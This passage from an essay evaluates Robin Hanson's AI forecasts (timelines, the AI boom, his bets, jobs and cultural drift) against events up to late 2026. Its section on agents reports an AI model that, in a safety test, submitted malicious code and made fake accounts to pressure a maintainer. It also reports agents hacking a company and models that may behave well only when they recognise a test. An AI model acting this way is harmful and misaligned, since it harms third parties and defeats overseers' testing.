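Hanson does not appear to have answered the essay directly. One of its readers defended him by raising a point Carlsmith had left out, that othering also leads people to imagine AIs as a single side. Clever people could probably overpower everyone else if they united, but they have little sense of belonging together, and their interests divide them. AIs might be divided in the same way. This argument challenges Kokotajlo's scenario, in which AIs join forces, but it is less convincing if many of them are copies of one model, as Kokotajlo suggested.

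### Cultural drift and "Don't Other AIs"

By autumn 2026 Hanson was writing mostly about cultural drift, meaning change in a society's norms and values without feedback on whether the changes help it to last. The title of his 29 September post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, nearly defines the term. In the past, much of the feedback was brutal, because cultures that adapted badly died out or broke apart. Hanson wrote in *Directed Culture Trials* (15 October) that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find another way to make cultures adapt.

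This supports the second step of the argument from descent. If human values are already drifting, a ban on advanced AI would not preserve them. In June 2022, Hanson had said that the fear of culture drifting out of a safe range might be a reason to slow change in general, but not AI in particular. Four years later, such drift was his main worry.

Hanson is very concerned about where human culture is going but relaxed about the values of AIs. These positions are compatible if what matters is whether a culture can survive, not how much it resembles the present one. By that standard, a strange AI civilisation that flourished would be a success. Carlsmith would first want to know whether anything in it was worth having. People who worry about AI could also cite cultural drift, since AIs trained on today's culture could inherit its faults and spread them faster.

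In the middle of this series, on 25 September 2026, Hanson returned to AI with *Don't Other AIs*. He began by asking Grok 4.6, a language model, to summarise how people usually "other" one another. He gave the same advice as in April 2023.

### Statements on AI's pace since April 2023

Hanson said much less about when human-level AI will arrive than about why people fear it. In the Quillette essay, he called recent progress "impressive" and wrote that the best AIs now seemed to pass the Turing test, because people mostly could not tell whether they were talking to a human or a machine. But he also called AIs "still quite weak", with "a long way to go before they'll have a big economic impact", and gave no date for human-level AI.

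On 31 May 2023 Hanson discussed AI risk with the philosopher Agnes Callard and the computer scientist David Duvenaud on *Minds Almost Meeting*, the podcast he hosts with Callard. He is not known to have given a revised date in that conversation or in the rest of 2023.

Hanson stated his later views most clearly in a two-hour debate with Liron Shapira, who thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Shapira's podcast released the debate on 8 July 2024 as *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*. Hanson said the measure he cared about most was the share of jobs, or of the whole economy, that AI and other computer automation had taken over. Shapira asked whether it was plausible that humans would still be doing some jobs better than AIs in 2100. "Right. That's not at all crazy," Hanson answered, according to the transcript in Shapira's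 *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024).

In this answer, Hanson agreed only that such a future was plausible, which is weaker than a forecast. Shapira reported him saying that human-level AI "could take a hundred years", and elsewhere wrote that Hanson seemed to think the gap was more than 50 years. Both figures are Shapira's paraphrases. They are consistent with Hanson's 2012 estimate of "at least a century", but do not show that he had reaffirmed or shortened it.

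Shapira wanted Hanson to watch instead how many kinds of task AI can handle, and how well. He mentioned Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, and language models that can deal with almost any question in English. Hanson replied that he would first need a theory of what else was going to happen, and a reason to believe it. His own measure, the share of jobs, closely fits his definition of human-level AI, but it lags behind AI's abilities because a system may be able to do a job years before firms have reorganised to use it. This makes the measure more useful for tracking AI's effects than for warning of what it can do.

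They also disagreed about what makes growth speed up. Hanson said that humans had had large brains for half a million years, and that culture set them apart by letting them collect and share improvements. He thought innovation usually depends more on diffusion, the spread of new methods, than on invention. He also argued that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the rest for long, because they depend on trade with it.

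Shapira answered that diffusion would take almost no time inside one large AI, where a discovery could pass from one part to another in under a millisecond. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, without the books and lessons that human players build up over generations. He also replied to the point about the world growing together, noting that apes and horses had not shared in human growth. AlphaZero only partly supports his case, because a chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result at once, whereas a new drug or a new way of running a factory has to be tried out in the world.

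Although Hanson predicted a slow future in some respects, his main scenario, in Shapira's summary, was a sudden fall in the economy's doubling time from 15 years to two months, which would mean growing 64-fold in a year. Hanson had described this growth transition in his March 2023 post and placed it somewhere in "the next few centuries". His estimate of the risk had changed little. Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, put Hanson's probability of doom at under 1 percent. Hanson still recommended waiting until AI's problems take a more concrete form.

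Hanson is not known to have revised his date for human-level AI between that debate and early December 2026, or to have said that better language models had changed his timeline. In September 2026 he posted median estimates that 12 percent of voters in the 2028 American presidential election would consult a language model, and that 78 percent of those would follow its recommendation. These estimates concern how much people will trust language models, and people can trust a model that is not close to human level.

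## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Hanson was wrong that the AI boom was past its peak in 2022 and that OpenAI's GPT models would earn very little. His view of architecture also fails the test he set for it. Some other claims, including his date for human-level AI, look less likely now but haven't been proved false, and several others have held up well.

| Claim | Test | Verdict |
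|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is at least a century away | Whether it arrives sooner | Not yet decidable, but looks less likely |
| The AI boom was past its peak by late 2022 | Revenue, investment and chip prices since then | Contradicted |
| GPT models would earn under $1 billion | OpenAI's revenue | Contradicted |
| Software would not upend the US economy by 2025 | Workers' share of national income | Supported |
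| AI progress comes mostly in small steps | How much of the gain comes from single innovations | Mixed |
| Architecture matters little | Whether a new design alone brings a tenfold gain | Contradicted |
| No single project will pull far ahead | Gaps between the leading developers | Supported so far |
| Intelligence consists of many partly general tools | Whether one method produces many abilities | Mixed |
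| Computing power alone is not enough | What produced the recent gains | Mixed |
| Automation changes jobs slowly | Employment and wages | Supported so far |
| Chatbots are unlike the AIs that people fear | What developers have built from them | True in 2023, much less so in 2026 |
| Problems show themselves on a small scale first | Incidents, and how reliably people detect them | Mixed |
| Early alarm makes people discount later warnings | Opinion polls | Not yet decidable, but looks less likely |

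### The date

Hanson gave his most precise date, a median of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, in a short, undated answer to a survey of six experts, *When will computers be smarter than humans?* The answer mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the AIs in the news, so it probably dates from around 2022. He was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on that. He also guessed that ems were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. His median therefore covers every route, which may be why it is earlier than the "several centuries" he got in November 2022 by projecting past trends.

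Nobody can score that forecast yet, but the assumption behind his original estimate, that progress would not accelerate, has failed. Wiblin reviewed the evidence in July 2026 in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since, or eightfold a year. By July the best models often completed tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from about 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before.

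Wiblin points out that METR's tasks are clearly specified and that software is probably what AI does best. METR timed people who had never seen the code before, and someone who worked on it every day might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. At the task length where a model succeeds half the time, it fails about a third of the tasks on every attempt.

AI's results in mathematics are more striking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Hanson had warned AI Impacts in 2019 against reasoning from one hard task to all tasks, as researchers did in the 1960s when they thought a machine that mastered chess could do anything. His warning still partly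 applies. Software can check a proof or a program automatically, which lets developers train a model on the result of each attempt, but much paid work can't be checked this way. Still, the proof is much harder to reconcile with his timeline than mastery of chess was, because people had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

Current forecasts put human-level AI far earlier than Hanson's median of 2150. In a November 2026 debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that even AI experts had underestimated progress. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by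 the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Such surprises are weaker evidence than they seem about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted the year's results about equally well. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace people. Hanson's date now depends mostly on a very wide gap between how AI scores on benchmarks and how well it can replace people.

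### The boom and the bets

In the 2022 podcast, Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that AI booms had come roughly every thirty years since the 1910s. He reasoned that if five earlier waves of excitement had come to nothing, the chance that this one was different was perhaps no more than one in five. He granted that a one in five chance could be worth attention.

One of the market signs Hanson named, higher computer prices, has since appeared. According to Wiblin, the price of computing power had fallen by about 30 percent a year for a decade. But the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin put the AI industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion.

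Revenue grew even faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, according to a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. It reached $47 billion in May, according to Wiblin. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

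Hanson had tracked a different measure, AI's share of all income. In the answer where he gave 2150, he called that share very low and slow to rise. It is still very low, since $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent of the world economy, but it is no longer rising slowly.

The boom could still end badly. The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. A crash would fit Hanson's view of booms, but it would not make his forecast that this one had peaked in 2022 correct. It would not settle the date either, since the internet kept spreading after internet shares crashed in 2000.

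Hanson has bet on some of these views. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) responded to predictions that software would soon take many more jobs by betting Chris Hallquist $1,200 to $100 that workers' share of US income, then 58 percent, would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. He also offered 20 to 1 that computer and electronics hardware, 1.56 percent of the US economy in 2012, would not rise above 5 percent by 2025, and one person took $50 of that. On 1 January 2025 he added that he had won "the bet" but could not find Hallquist.

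He did worse on language models. Hanson had a bet with Alex Tabarrok about revenue from the GPT models. According to *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, he bet that they would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, though Hanson had said the bet ran for about ten years. The question's 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1 percent chance of winning. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 alone was $3.7 billion, according to a report listed in *Try o3-pro in ChatGPT for $1*, a post on whether AI is a bubble. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that annual revenue was "well more" than the $13 billion then reported (Ma, 2025). Hanson loses the bet under either deadline, though neither he nor Tabarrok is known to have announced a settlement.

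Hanson was right that software would not transform the whole economy by 2025, but wrong about how much people would pay for one product.

### Fast progress, jumps and leads

Only a project pulling far ahead of all the others would count as foom. Progress can be fast without coming in jumps, and even jumps don't necessarily put one project that far ahead.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments close to the ones Hanson asked for in 2019. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers estimated that other known innovations multiplied that gain by less than ten. Most of the gain they could explain came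 from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power.

The transformer's advantage exceeds Hanson's tenfold mark at large scale but is modest on small models, which helps explain how an experienced researcher could conclude that designs hardly matter. But the transformer did not let a single team leap ahead, which was Hanson's real concern. Google researchers published it in 2017, and competitors adopted it.

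The causes of more recent progress are harder to separate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) reports that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas linking error to computing power and data would suggest a slowdown, so added computing power is probably not the whole explanation. One large discovery or many small ones could produce the same curve.

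AI's usefulness can also jump while its abilities improve steadily. In late 2025, many programmers decided within about two months that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had gone from useless to indispensable. Wiblin attributes this to models becoming less likely to fail at any single step. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes about 90 percent. Such smooth progress gives people little warning, which weakens Hanson's argument that steady improvement makes an early surprise unlikely.

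He has been right so far that no project would leave the rest behind. On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. By mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead, with OpenAI second and Google third. Public rankings could hide a large lead, because companies keep stronger models to themselves. But in October OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers. Anthropic's proof came from an internal model, according to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This suggests that the two companies were close in private as well.

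### Many tools or one method

In 2019 Hanson compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, in which 100 lines do 90 percent of the work. Someone who understood those 100 lines would still lack all the small pieces that handle rare situations. He told AI Impacts that evolution took a long time to find those pieces, and that no easy learning algorithm would find them outside the environment where they evolved.

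Hanson expected that people would have to work out most of a mind's contents piece by piece, and language models make that look much less likely. Developers train a single model on a huge amount of text and get a system that translates, writes programs and proves theorems, so a fairly general method has produced a great many abilities that nobody programmed. Hanson's picture of what a mind contains could still be right, because the model may have learned a mass of specific tools.

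AI's uneven abilities are evidence for Hanson's view. According to Wiblin, companies tend to make large gains in whichever narrow skill they focus on, most recently coding. Models still struggle to run a shop or a café, which involves many small, messy problems with staff, suppliers and paperwork. If intelligence had a simple core that current models had found, a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to run a shop.

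His claim about computing power has fared similarly. Sceptics had named obstacles such as models' inability to keep learning after training, but Wiblin knew of no progress on these before the leap in AI agents. More data, more computing power and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, seem to have been enough to produce it. Computing power was not enough without data and a training method, so Hanson's claim is literally true. But in 2019 he also doubted that the machine learning of the time was close to what human-level AI would need, and larger versions of similar methods have achieved much more than he expected.

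### Jobs and wages

Hanson and Keller Scholl do not appear to have extended their study of job automation past 2019, so the measurement Hanson most wanted people to track is missing for the years when it would be useful. Other data show little change overall. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

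That is about 5,000 a month. According to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), 4.8 million American jobs disappear in an ordinary month and roughly 5 million new ones are created. The layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.1 percent of normal job losses. This count is rough, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it was the cause. It also leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI. The economist quoted in the article said that AI had so far only increased the number of jobs.

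Two studies from 2025, which predate the AI agents of 2026, found different effects of AI on workers. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI.

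Programming shows why AI's economic effects can lag far behind its abilities. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. This is the slow adoption Hanson expected, though the findings do not show how long the delay will last.

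### From chatbots to agents

In March 2023, Hanson remarked that chatbots were unlike the systems people feared, which was a fair description of ChatGPT. Within three and a half years, developers had turned the same kind of model into agents that work alone for hours and help build their successors.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and Claude could lead work without having come up with the ideas behind it. Epoch AI tested that harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and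 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. AI now speeds up AI research but is still far from redesigning itself within days.

Agents have also misbehaved in the way Hanson said he was waiting to see, in settings where they could have done real damage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It reported no harm. Separately that summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a note accompanying Wiblin's review.

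Hanson expected problems to appear on a small scale first, and these did. By his own rule, they also weaken the case for waiting, since engineers now have concrete failures to work on. But following that rule is safe only if failures keep appearing while they are still minor. When the institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their output mentioned being tested more often. They may have become better behaved, or only better at recognising a test. This makes the results harder to trust than those of a car crash test, since a car can't recognise that it is being tested.

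In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims conflict with their developers', was low as of July. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, which becomes less reassuring as models improve. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

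### Early alarm

Hanson told AI Impacts that people would probably remember the wave of concern about AI as another case of computer people exaggerating, and he feared they would discount later warnings.

The polls so far do not suggest that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI. Nearly half of American adults were at least somewhat concerned about extinction in YouGov's 2023 survey, and AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast. The questions differ, so the two polls do not show a trend. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, said attention to the issue surged when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction.

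Hanson's mechanism depends on people living through a false alarm. Since 2019 they have instead watched AI become more powerful, which makes old warnings look early rather than foolish. A long slump in AI, or ten more years without a disaster, would test the mechanism better.
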